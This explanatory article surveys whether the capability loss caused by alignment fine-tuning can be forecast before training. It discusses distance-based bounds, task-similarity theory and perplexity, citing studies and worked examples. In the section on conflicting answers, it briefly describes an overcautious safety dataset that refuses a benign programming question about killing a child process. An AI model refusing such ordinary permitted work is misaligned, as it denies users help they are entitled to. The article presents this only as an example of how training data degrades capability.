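# Predicting capability loss from alignment fine-tuning data before training begins

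## What is predicted, and what can be measured before training

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a small, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, gives answers people prefer and declines dangerous requests. The examples used for this are called alignment data. The same training can make the model worse at tasks it did well before, such as mathematics, programming or recalling facts, and developers usually learn how much worse only by training the model and testing the result. A forecast would instead estimate the loss in advance from the alignment data and the starting model (the model as it is before the run). Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from models with downloadable weights and between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside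 a model. How far that evidence applies to the largest commercial systems is unknown.

### How fine-tuning works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It learns these probabilities from a huge body of text in pretraining. A pretrained model writes fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a geography question, it may write more geography questions (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers. For each pair, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, then adjusts the model's weights (its parameters) slightly to make the answer more probable. The program normally does this only for the answer's tokens, not the prompt's,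 so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

An instruction example in alignment data might pair the request "Put this in simpler words: the committee deferred its determination" with the answer "The committee put off its decision." A refusal example might pair a request for bomb-making instructions with "I can't help with that, but I can explain how bomb disposal teams work." Safety data is the part of alignment data that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, as in the second example, or to reason about harm.

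Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the judges' choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method that trains on the pairs directly, without reinforcement learning, by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

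Any of these methods can change all the weights or only a few. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original weights and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they added to a frozen weight matrix W, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with an inner dimension of 8 together hold 65,536. On GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. The training settings are the choice between LoRA and full training, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples go into one update), the number of passes through the data, and the optimizer (the rule for computing updates).

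### A short history of the alignment tax

The worry that alignment reduces ability is about as old as language-model assistants. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues examined whether alignment imposes a "tax" on performance. They tested a very light intervention, either putting fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of each task or training the model to behave as though those conversations were there. With the conversations in place, smaller models wrote worse Python code, but models of 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. On Lambada, a test of guessing a passage's last word, models of every size did slightly worse.

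The capability loss was larger when OpenAI built InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labelers, fitted a reward model to rankings for 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000. The largest model's score fell from 69.75 to 51.95 on SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, and from 35.27 to 27.78 on DROP, which tests simple reasoning with numbers in a passage. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning raised the scores to 69.93 and 33.34. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a heavier penalty for moving away from its earlier outputs did not repair the losses, even at 100 times the usual strength.

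Training practice has changed since those results. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 combinations of model and training method. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, along with gains in mathematics. A forecaster today is therefore mostly looking for modest losses, some of them masked by gains. Researchers now also use the term "safety tax" for the drawbacks of safety training, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes the difficulty of implementing a method in that tax. Of these drawbacks, only the lost ability might be predictable from the data.

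### Capability loss

The quantity to forecast is a subtraction:

capability loss = test score before fine-tuning − test score after fine-tuning.

Capability loss is a model's score before alignment fine-tuning minus its score after. A model that scores 70% before and 64% after has a loss of 6 points, and a negative loss is a gain. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax by the same subtraction.

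The measured capability loss depends heavily on how the test is set up. On DROP, the version of InstructGPT trained with pretraining text scored 1.9 points below GPT-3 when the prompt contained a few worked examples, but 12.3 points below when it contained none. A forecast of the loss is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the prompt format.

The size of a reported loss also depends on the unit. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports forgetting as a percentage of the starting score. LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, fell from 37.27 to 24.05 after training on five narrow writing tasks in a row. That is a loss of 13.2 points, or 35% of the starting score. But MMLU has four options per question, so guessing earns 25% on average, and the model lost all of its original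 margin above chance.

Average scores can also hide offsetting gains and losses. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, then after fine-tuning misses 12 of those and correctly answers 6 that it previously missed. The capability loss is only 6 points, even though the model lost 12 correct answers. Harmon and colleagues count the 12 as forgetting and the 6 as a separate quantity because, they argue, knowing one fact does not make up for losing another. They then subtract the changes between right and wrong answers that lucky guessing would produce. For four-option questions and scores of 70% and 64%, their formula attributes changes from right to wrong on 3.6% of the questions to luck.

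Some papers measure forgetting by the model's loss on pretraining text rather than by test scores. Loss here means the number that training reduces, which is high when the model gives low probability to the text. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measures forgetting as the rise in this loss, and *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also scores the fine-tuned model on pretraining text. This loss changes smoothly and takes little compute to measure, but it does not measure capability directly. A model that has picked up an assistant's style may give less probability to ordinary web pages and still pass the same exams, and errors on a few critical tokens can ruin a calculation while barely changing the average loss.

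Whether a model appears to gain or lose capability can depend on the measure. In the 7-billion-parameter models of *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026), a score for overlap with reference answers rose from 0.292 to 0.506 over repeated fine-tuning. But accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the same field fell by 2.4 to 3.8 points in every chained run longer than one pass. Part of that fall may be due to format, since the models also put less probability on the valid answer letters.

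### Perplexity and KL divergence

Two measurements come up again and again in this literature. Perplexity expresses how surprised a model is by a text. Take an answer of three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is the cube root of that, 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. For an answer of T tokens,

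perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p(token | everything before it) ).

The starting model's perplexity on the alignment answers measures how unlikely it would be to write them itself. High perplexity can come from unfamiliar facts, an unfamiliar style or plain errors, and the number alone does not show which.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

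Let p be a fair coin, (0.5, 0.5), and q a biased one, (0.9, 0.1). Then KL(p‖q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while KL(q‖p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The order matters because KL averages the log ratio over the first distribution. Half of the fair coin's tosses land on the side to which q assigns a probability of only 0.1, so that side adds a large term to KL(p‖q).

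Researchers use KL divergence to measure two different things in this field. The first is how much the word frequencies of the alignment data differ from those of the pretraining text, which anyone with both texts can compute before training. The second is drift, which is how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Researchers can't compute drift exactly until the fine-tuned model exists.

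### What a forecaster has to work with

The predictors that take the least compute are the number of examples, their length, the variety of their vocabulary, and the share of near-duplicates, all of which can be measured from the data alone. These measures are the same for every model, so they cannot by themselves explain why a dataset reduces one model's capabilities but not another's.

A forecaster with access to the starting model can run it over the alignment data without changing any weights (a forward pass) and record the perplexity. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for forecasting fine-tuning results, lists perplexity among the "static" features of a dataset, but perplexity depends on the model as well as the data.

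Gradients cost more and offer more detail. A gradient records, for every weight, how fast the loss on some text would change if that weight changed. Let g_math be the gradient on a set of mathematics problems and g_new the gradient on an alignment example. One plain training step on the example, at learning rate η, changes the loss on the mathematics problems by about

−η ⟨g_math, g_new⟩,

where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. If the sum is negative, the step makes the mathematics loss rise. A number like this is an influence estimate. Sun and colleagues use the same approximation during training, to strip from each safety update the part that would disturb general abilities. It holds for one small step from the current weights, and a full run takes many.

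A trial run is a short piece of actual training. In the *TuneAhead* experiments, it lasts 100 steps and takes about eight minutes, compared with roughly three GPU-hours for a full run. It is also the first kind of evidence that reflects training settings such as the learning rate, which don't affect perplexity measured before training.

Finally, developers can compute drift from the finished model. *RL's Razor* (2025) ties forgetting to drift on the new task, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between the two. Drift is not a forecast, though papers often call it a predictor or an indicator of forgetting. It requires the finished model, and by then the developer could test the model for forgetting directly.

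Converting any of these measurements into a predicted capability loss requires results from earlier fine-tuning runs on a number of datasets. Without those results, a perplexity of 4, for example, can't be translated into a loss of any particular number of points.

### What "reliable" can mean

A predictor might put datasets in the right order of harm, estimate the loss in points, or support a decision to run or not to run. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Take five invented datasets, two invented predictors, and a developer who will accept a loss of at most 3 points:

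| Dataset | True loss (points) | Predictor X | Predictor Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 7 | 0.6 |
| C | 2.0 | 9 | 2.3 |
| D | 3.5 | 14 | 3.2 |
| E | 6.0 | 20 | 5.5 |

Predictor X ranks the five datasets correctly, but its predictions are off by 8.2 points on average. A developer who relied on them would reject all five datasets, including three that were fine. Predictor Y puts A and B in the wrong order, but it is off by 0.4 points on average and gets every decision right. X is still the better tool for someone who only wants to find the least harmful of the five.

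Something like Predictor X exists. Luo and colleagues tested a baseline that forecasts a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score after fine-tuning from perplexity. Its forecasts correlated with the true scores at 0.92, which sounds excellent. Yet the root-mean-square error, a typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones, was 6.58 points, and only 32.8% of forecasts fell within 3 points of the truth. The correlation was high because the runs ended up so far apart: the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 17 points. A miss of 6.6 points is small next to that spread and hopeless for telling a two-point loss from a five-point one. (The baseline predicts the final score and not the loss, but with a single starting model the two differ by a constant, so the error in points is the same.)

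Measurement noise also limits how accurate any forecast can be. If a test has 1,000 questions and fine-tuning changes 120 answers from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, the measured loss is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone.

How well a predictor selects runs for full training depends on the score threshold the developer sets. The complete *TuneAhead* system, which had a prediction error of only 1.47 points, did very well at identifying runs that would score above 55% on MMLU. 38.2% of the test runs scored above that threshold, and the system would have selected 36.1% for full training, including 94.5% of the successful runs and almost no failures. At a threshold of 70%, which only 2.9% of runs passed, the system would have selected 8.8%, and about seven in ten of those would have fallen short.

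## The view that distance between distributions sets the loss

Alignment data rarely looks like the text from which a model learned its earlier abilities. A set of refusals contains no proofs, and the answers in an instruction dataset are tidier than most of the web. One would naturally expect a model to forget more when this mismatch is larger. If so, a developer could forecast the capability loss without any training by measuring the distance between the alignment data and text that exercises an ability, such as mathematics problems with solutions. Support for this view comes mostly from domain adaptation, the study of models that are trained on one kind of data and then applied to another.

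### The domain adaptation bound

The standard result is due to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from some users' email and then has to work for a new user, whose email looks different. The data the filter learns from is the source, and the data on which its errors count is the target. Each consists of a probability distribution over inputs and a rule that gives the right label for each input. For every classifier h in some class H, such as all linear classifiers,

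target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d(source, target) + λ.

The two errors are the probabilities that h mislabels a random input from the source and from the target. λ is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint classifier, the one in H for which that sum is smallest. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs, so it runs from 0 to 2. When researchers estimate d from samples, the bound gains one more term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

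The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. Wherever h errs on a target input, either h* also errs or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement rate on the target. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than their disagreement rate on the source. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*. For example, if the source error of h is 0.05, ½ d is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, the target error of h is at most 0.19.

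For alignment, the source is the alignment data, the target is an old ability such as mathematics, and h is the fine-tuned model. The model has just trained on the alignment data, so its source error should be low. λ should usually be low too, since existing assistants can both refuse dangerous requests and solve equations. The main worry is therefore the divergence, which a developer can estimate from samples of the two kinds of text without knowing any right answers.

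The fit is loose, though. The theorem covers classifiers with two labels, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. It also limits the error after training, when a forecaster wants the change in error. Subtracting the starting model's error on the old ability from both sides gives

capability loss ≤ source error + ½ d + λ − error before fine-tuning.

### The distance from refusals to ordinary text

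Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source samples from target samples. If it mislabels a fraction a of the source samples and b of the target samples, the estimate is 2(1 − a − b). Identical distributions give about 0, because no classifier can tell them apart better than chance.

Refusals are very easy to recognize. Suppose a classifier distinguishes them from ordinary text with a 1% error rate on each. The estimated divergence is then 2(1 − 2 × 0.01) = 1.96, and the bound on the model's error after fine-tuning is half of that, 0.98, plus the source error and λ. A model that scores 70% on mathematics before fine-tuning has an error of 0.30, so the bound limits its capability loss to 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68, plus the source error and λ. Since the model cannot lose more than 0.70, the bound rules out nothing if the source error and λ add up to at least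 0.02.

The figure of 1.96 is also a proxy. Finding the classifier with the lowest possible error is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use the one a training algorithm finds, which can only make the estimate too low. The estimate is also for a simpler divergence, based on single classifiers instead of pairs, which is a lower bound on the divergence in the theorem. The true value therefore lies between 1.96 and 2, which makes the bound slightly worse.

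For a forecaster, a bigger problem is that many datasets would get nearly the same number. A good classifier can probably tell mathematics problems from refusals, customer service chats and poetry with almost no mistakes, so the estimated divergence would be close to 2 for all three. A weaker classifier would spread the numbers out, but the result would then depend on the choice of classifier as well as on the data. With an error of 20% on each kind of text, for example, the estimate falls to 1.2.

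### A version for language models

Grangier and Iter (2021), in *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, derived a bound that applies to text directly. If a model trains on a distribution of text D, its loss on another distribution T satisfies

loss on T ≤ H(T) + KL(T, D) + ε.

H(T) is the entropy of T, the lowest loss any model could reach on it. KL(T, D) is the KL divergence with T first, and ε is a small number. In the alignment case, D is the alignment data and T is text that exercises the old ability. The paper uses the result to compare sources of pretraining text. Given two large general datasets, a model trained on the one with the lower KL divergence from the text of interest should do better in the long run.

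The bound holds with high probability if the training set is large enough, the model has enough capacity, and training finds the weights with the lowest loss. Under those conditions the model reproduces D almost exactly. The loss of D on T is −Σ T(y) ln D(y), which equals H(T) + KL(T, D), so in the limit the bound is practically an equality and much more precise than the classifier bound. But alignment training never gets near that limit. A model that reached it would retain nothing from pretraining except what is also in the alignment data.

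The proof also assumes that D gives every possible text some probability, and alignment data taken literally does not. Suppose T consists of two equally likely texts, an explanation and a worked calculation, and D gives the calculation a probability of q and the explanation the rest. Then

KL(T, D) = ½ ln( 0.5 / (1 − q) ) + ½ ln( 0.5 / q ).

At q = 0.01 this is 1.61 nats, and at q = 0.000001 it is 6.21 nats. At q = 0 both it and the bound are infinite. A dataset made up entirely of refusals contains no worked calculations, so the forecast for mathematics would be an infinite loss. A real language model's actual loss stays finite because the model gives every token some probability.

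A forecaster would avoid the infinity by smoothing, which gives unseen text a small probability. The result then depends on the probability chosen, as the jump from 1.61 to 6.21 shows. Ben-David and colleagues chose their classifier-based divergence partly because nobody can estimate KL divergence accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions.

### Starting weights and training settings

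Neither bound contains the starting model's weights or the learning rate. The classifier bound holds for every h in the class, so it applies to the model both before and after fine-tuning. If the learning rate is zero, the model does not change and the capability loss is zero, but the distance between the alignment data and the mathematics problems is the same as in a run that wrecks the model. Less extreme cases matter more in practice, because two runs at different learning rates can learn the new data equally well and forget different amounts.

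Grangier and Iter treat fine-tuning separately, and there the settings do appear. After n steps at learning rate η, the weights are within

η × n × g

of where they started, where g is the largest update before the learning rate scales it. If the loss on the old text can rise by at most K per unit of distance in the weights, the model's loss on that text rises by at most K × η × n × g. Halving the learning rate halves this limit. The alignment data enters only through g, so this inequality says a lot about the settings and almost nothing about which dataset is worse.

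Both domain adaptation results are also upper bounds, so a dataset with a lower bound can still cause a larger loss. Suppose dataset A has a bound of 50 points and an actual loss of 1, while dataset B has a bound of 30 points and an actual loss of 8. Both bounds are correct, but a developer who chose the dataset with the lower bound would lose 7 more points.

### Similar inputs with conflicting answers

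A small distance can also be misleading. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) examines methods that transform the source and target inputs until their distributions match. It gives an example in which the transformed distributions match perfectly but the classifier fails on the target data.

Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right label is 1 when the input is above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right label is 1 when the input is below 1½. A single rule that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere is right for both. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so the distance between them is zero by any measure. But the right label is now 1 in the upper half for the source and 1 in the lower half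 for the target. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is right for one set and wrong for the other, so its error rates on the two sets always add up to 1.

The bound still holds in this example because λ rises from 0 to 1 as the divergence falls to 0. But measuring λ requires labeled target data, which in the alignment problem means knowing how well one model can do on both tasks. A forecaster who looked only at the distance would see 0, its best possible value, even though this is the worst possible case. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, and argued that successful adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about things nobody can observe.

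Zhao and colleagues proposed a bound that replaces λ with a direct measure of how much the two labeling rules differ. That term vanishes if the rules agree everywhere, leaving only the distance between the input distributions. Otherwise, it remains even when the two distributions match.

Alignment data can contain this kind of conflict. A programming test might ask how to kill a child process, and an overcautious safety dataset might pair the same question with a refusal. Comparing only the prompts, or their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), would show no distance between them, even though training on the refusal would hurt the model's performance on the test.

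Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, built a bound around such conflicts. They considered a developer who trains a model on a new task while also penalizing its loss on a set of safety data, with a weight w on the penalty. The capability gap is how far the model's loss on the new task ends up above the best achievable. It satisfies

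capability gap ≤ w × Σ P(x) × KL(safety answers to x ‖ task answers to x),

where the sum covers only prompts x that occur in both datasets, and P(x) is the prompt's share of the safety data. If shared prompts make up 2% of the safety data, their answers differ by 3 nats, and w is 0.5, the gap is at most 0.03 nats. With no shared prompts it is zero. So in this theory, two datasets with nothing in common do not interfere, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that distance causes the loss.

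They tested the theory on Llama-2-7B, which they first trained on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4. They then fine-tuned the model on other datasets, using Orca as the safety data. The gap was smallest for Commitpackft, a collection of code edits whose prompts overlap little with Orca's. That fits the theorem, but the datasets differ in other ways. For example, an edited program mostly repeats the original, which might also keep the gap small.

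The result is limited as a forecast of forgetting because it concerns how well a model learns a new task under a penalty, not how much of an old ability it loses. It also assumes that the model can fit both sets of answers perfectly, so that changing the response to one prompt need not affect any other. Real networks use the same weights for all prompts, so changing one response can affect others, and InstructGPT's losses on reading comprehension are hard to attribute to labelers giving conflicting answers to the same test questions.

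### The case for distance

Defenders of the distance view can concede that the bounds are useless as estimates of the error rate and still argue that greater distance goes with higher error. Ben-David and colleagues made this case with Amazon product reviews. They trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of one type of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing was well above ½ on its own, so the bound was useless for predicting the error rate, since random guessing already achieves an error of ½. But source products that were further from clothing produced higher errors. The researchers could ignore λ because words like "excellent" and "defective" mean much the same in every kind of review, so one classifier can work for all of them.

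In another experiment, on language models, Chen and colleagues looked at how much of the Orca training survived when the developer no longer had Orca and used a substitute in the penalty. They compared two substitutes, both versions of the instruction dataset Alpaca. One had answers from GPT-4, like Orca, and the other had answers from an older OpenAI model. The GPT-4 version preserved the Orca behavior better at every penalty weight they tried. Since the two versions had identical prompts, the difference must come from the answers. This is good evidence that closeness matters, at least for data meant to preserve an earlier behavior, but weaker evidence about alignment data meant to change one.

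Newer theory has tried to fill gaps in the older bounds. *HySim-LLM* (Jaberi-Douraki, Sholehrasa and colleagues, 2025) states a bound on the quantity a forecaster wants, the loss after fine-tuning minus the starting model's loss, in terms of a distance between embeddings. However, the paper only sketches a proof, leaves the constants unspecified and reports no test. The distance term also shrinks toward zero as the number of source examples grows, which is hard to believe, because collecting more text from one distribution doesn't bring that distribution closer to another.

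In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) derived bounds on forgetting for a model that learns several tasks in order, with one pass through each. The bounds depend on the learning rate, the amount of data and the distance between tasks, measured as the squared gap between their ideal weights. A larger distance never lowers the bound. In their experiments with small neural networks on image tasks, forgetting increased as the tasks became less similar, as the theory suggests.

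The bound includes the learning rate but does not track its effect on forgetting. As the step size approaches zero for two tasks in Cao and colleagues' strongly convex case (where the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), the weights stop moving and forgetting vanishes, but the bound approaches 12 times the squared length of the first task's ideal weights plus 6 times the squared gap between the tasks. A language model's loss also isn't bowl-shaped. Cao and colleagues note that an upper bound of this kind cannot capture cases where forgetting falls as tasks become less similar, and such cases are easy to construct.

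### When more distance means less forgetting

The simplest model has two weights and one example per task. It predicts w · x, the sum of each weight times the matching input. Task 1 has the input x₁ = (1, 0), and task 2 has an input x₂ of length 1 at an angle θ to x₁. The weights (1, 1) solve both tasks, so the tasks do not conflict. Training starts from (0, 0) and runs to convergence on task 1 and then on task 2. In this kind of model, gradient descent always stops at the solution to the current task that is nearest to the weights it had when that task began.

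After task 1 the weights are (1, 0), which give the right answer, 1. If θ is 45°, x₂ is about (0.71, 0.71) and the right answer for task 2 is 1.41, but the model predicts 0.71. Training on task 2 moves the weights along x₂ until the prediction for that task is right, at (1.5, 0.5). The prediction on task 1 is now 1.5 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.25. At 90°, x₂ is (0, 1). Training moves the weights to (1, 1), and the prediction on task 1 is still 1. At 0° the two tasks are the same and the weights don't move.

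In general, let c be the length of the part of the shared solution that is at right angles to x₁, which is 1 here. The error on task 2 before training on it is c sin θ, so the weights move by that amount along x₂. A fraction cos θ of the movement lies along x₁ and changes the answer to task 1. The forgetting, measured as squared error, is therefore

c² cos²θ sin²θ.

| Angle between the inputs | Movement of the weights (c = 1) | Fraction that affects task 1 | Forgetting |
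|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 75° | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The further apart the tasks are, the more the model has to learn and the further its weights move, but less of that movement disturbs the old task. Forgetting is therefore worst when the angle between the tasks is 45°, and a forecast that rises steadily with distance would be wrong for every larger angle.

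*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for tasks with many examples and many weights. Two such tasks have several angles between them, and the model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, exactly when each angle is 0° or 90°. The paper's worst-case formula after one round of training has the same cos²θ sin²θ shape, with an extra factor of ½ because it averages over the two tasks.

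They also found that the worst angle depends on repetition. If training alternates between the two tasks, there is less forgetting overall, but the angle that causes the most forgetting moves toward zero. Their formula puts it at 45° after one round and about 18° after five. Even in this tiny model, then, a developer could not use distance to rank datasets by expected forgetting without knowing the training schedule.

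Earlier work by Doan and colleagues suggested that forgetting increases when two tasks are more alike. Evron and colleagues traced their disagreement with this result to a loose upper bound in the earlier analysis. The bound grew with similarity even where actual forgetting did not, so its trend was not reliable evidence of how similarity affects forgetting.

Ramasesh and colleagues found the same peak in neural networks, which forgot the most when image tasks were of intermediate similarity. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) reproduced the effect mathematically in two-layer networks that learn to imitate other networks. The reason was less obvious in these networks than in the regression example, and *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) described the mechanism as unclear before trying to explain it.

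The peak is not universal, however. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, showed that it depends on how much spare capacity the model has. They created a second task by randomly rotating a fraction α of the dimensions of the first task's data, so a larger α means less similar tasks. For a linear model with far more weights than the data needs, the worst-case forgetting, on a normalized scale, is

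α²(1 − α)²,

which peaks at 0.0625 when half the dimensions rotate and returns to zero when all of them do. For a model with barely enough weights to fit the data, it is 2α, which rises steadily from 0 to 2. The first formula matches the peak in the regression example and the second matches the intuition behind the distance view. They also saw both patterns in a small neural network trained on scrambled images.

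It's hard to say which case applies to a language model. A model with 7 billion weights has plenty of room to learn a few thousand refusals, which suggests a peak. But developers now pretrain models of this size on far more tokens than the models have weights, so older abilities may leave little spare capacity. LoRA makes the question harder because it trains only a small number of weights.

The definition of distance matters too. In the regression example, the inputs differ but a single set of weights solves both tasks. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) instead measured the distance between the ideal weights for each task. With two tasks, forgetting grew with that distance, as the simple view predicts. With four tasks, where the first two used the same features and the last two used different ones, making the tasks less alike could reduce forgetting.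 Assistants usually go through several stages of training, so the four-task case may be more relevant.

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no statistically significant effect of task similarity on its own, and suggested that its effect depends on how complex the tasks are.

The distance view holds up best at small distances. In both the regression example and the formulas of Goldfarb and colleagues, forgetting goes to zero as the second task becomes identical to the first. Alignment data is therefore probably safe when its prompts and answers both closely resemble what the model already does well. Large distances are much harder to interpret. Refusals are very different from mathematical text, and depending on the model, they could be at the distance where forgetting peaks or well beyond it.

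## The view that likelihood under the model gives the best warning

Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, because the same answers can be likely under one model and very unlikely under another. If perplexity is a good predictor, the second model will lose more capability by training on them. The distance between two sets of text is the same for both models. Measuring perplexity also requires no access to the model's original training text.

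### From unlikely tokens to large updates

During SFT, each token in an answer pushes the model toward producing that token. If the model gives the token a probability of p, the push on the token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) has size 1 − p. At p = 0.9, the push is 0.1 and the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At p = 0.01, the push is 0.99 and the loss is about 4.6. Text that the model was already likely to write should therefore change it little, while text full of unlikely tokens should cause large updates, some of which will disturb older abilities.

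Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derived a bound on forgetting from this idea. For one training step at learning rate η on a batch with average loss L,

increase in loss on old text ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. At small learning rates the first term dominates, so a batch with four times the loss has twice the limit.

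The proof uses the loss to bound how much one step can change the log-probability of any old text. A step moves the weights by η times the length of the gradient, and the log-probability changes by at most a constant times that movement, plus a smaller second-order term. The length of the gradient is at most a constant times the gap between the model's probabilities and the data's. By Pinsker's inequality, that gap is at most √(2 KL(data‖model)), and this KL divergence is never larger than the loss.

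The proof assumes that the inputs and weights stay within fixed limits, that the network's functions are smooth, and that training uses plain gradient descent. The last assumption matters most because Prashant and colleagues ran their experiments with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. AdamW divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves the updates about the same. When they cut the maximum allowed gradient length from 1 to 0.01 in one control, training Qwen3-4B on new facts, the average capability loss on four general tests fell only from 9.6 to 8.3 points. Under AdamW, whether successive gradients point in similar directions probably matters more than their size, because updates in conflicting directions cancel out.

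The step from KL divergence to loss also discards useful information. Suppose the model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each. A dataset that always uses the first word and one that uses each word half the time both have a perplexity of 2. Every example in the first dataset pushes the model toward the same word, but in the second the pushes cancel and the model has nothing to learn. The same cancellation happens, on average, when a model trains on answers sampled from its own unaltered probabilities. Perplexity can also be high just because many continuations were reasonable, as in fiction.

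For very unlikely tokens, the bound keeps rising after the push has almost stopped growing. When p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, which raises the bound by 41%, but the push only grows from 0.99 to 0.9999.

Perplexity measured before training also determines only the first step's limit. In an invented example with a run of 500 steps, dataset A has a loss of 4 for the first 50 steps and 0.25 for the rest, while dataset B has a loss of 1 throughout. Adding up √L over the run gives 325 for A and 500 for B, so B has the higher limit even though its starting perplexity is 2.7 and A's is 55.

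Prashant and colleagues used the bound to design FINCH, a learning-rate schedule that sets η in proportion to 1/√L and so takes smaller steps on high-loss batches. They tested it on facts about 200 invented authors, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician, using two models for each. Summed across the six combinations, the average capability losses were 61.9 points with ordinary SFT and 3.9 with FINCH. On the invented authors, Qwen3-4B reached 83.5% with SFT but lost 9.6 points elsewhere, while with FINCH it reached 83.3% and lost nothing.

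This is good evidence that high-loss steps cause much of the damage. But it weakens the case for forecasting from the data alone, because training on the same dataset, with the same perplexity, lowered scores by about ten points under one schedule and not at all under another. At best, a developer who has already fixed the training settings can use perplexity to rank datasets.

### A thousand fine-tuned models

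Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of perplexity as a predictor, reported in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They launched 1,070 training runs on 12 pretrained models of about 7 billion parameters, and 1,059 finished. Their ten datasets covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older question-answering tasks. In the main comparison, they trained each model on 1,000 examples from one dataset and scored it on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge, exam questions and instruction following. They report results mainly for ten of the models.

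Datasets with lower perplexity under a model generally gave that model a better average change in score. Harada and colleagues call this correlation clear in many tasks and models, but their discussion gives no coefficient. For topical similarity between the training data and the benchmarks, they report a coefficient of 0.112, which is not statistically significant and would explain about 1% of the variation. Training on mathematics data did improve scores on mathematics tests, so topic matters for particular abilities. But likelihood under the model predicted the average change better than topical similarity did, which counts against the simplest version of the distance view.

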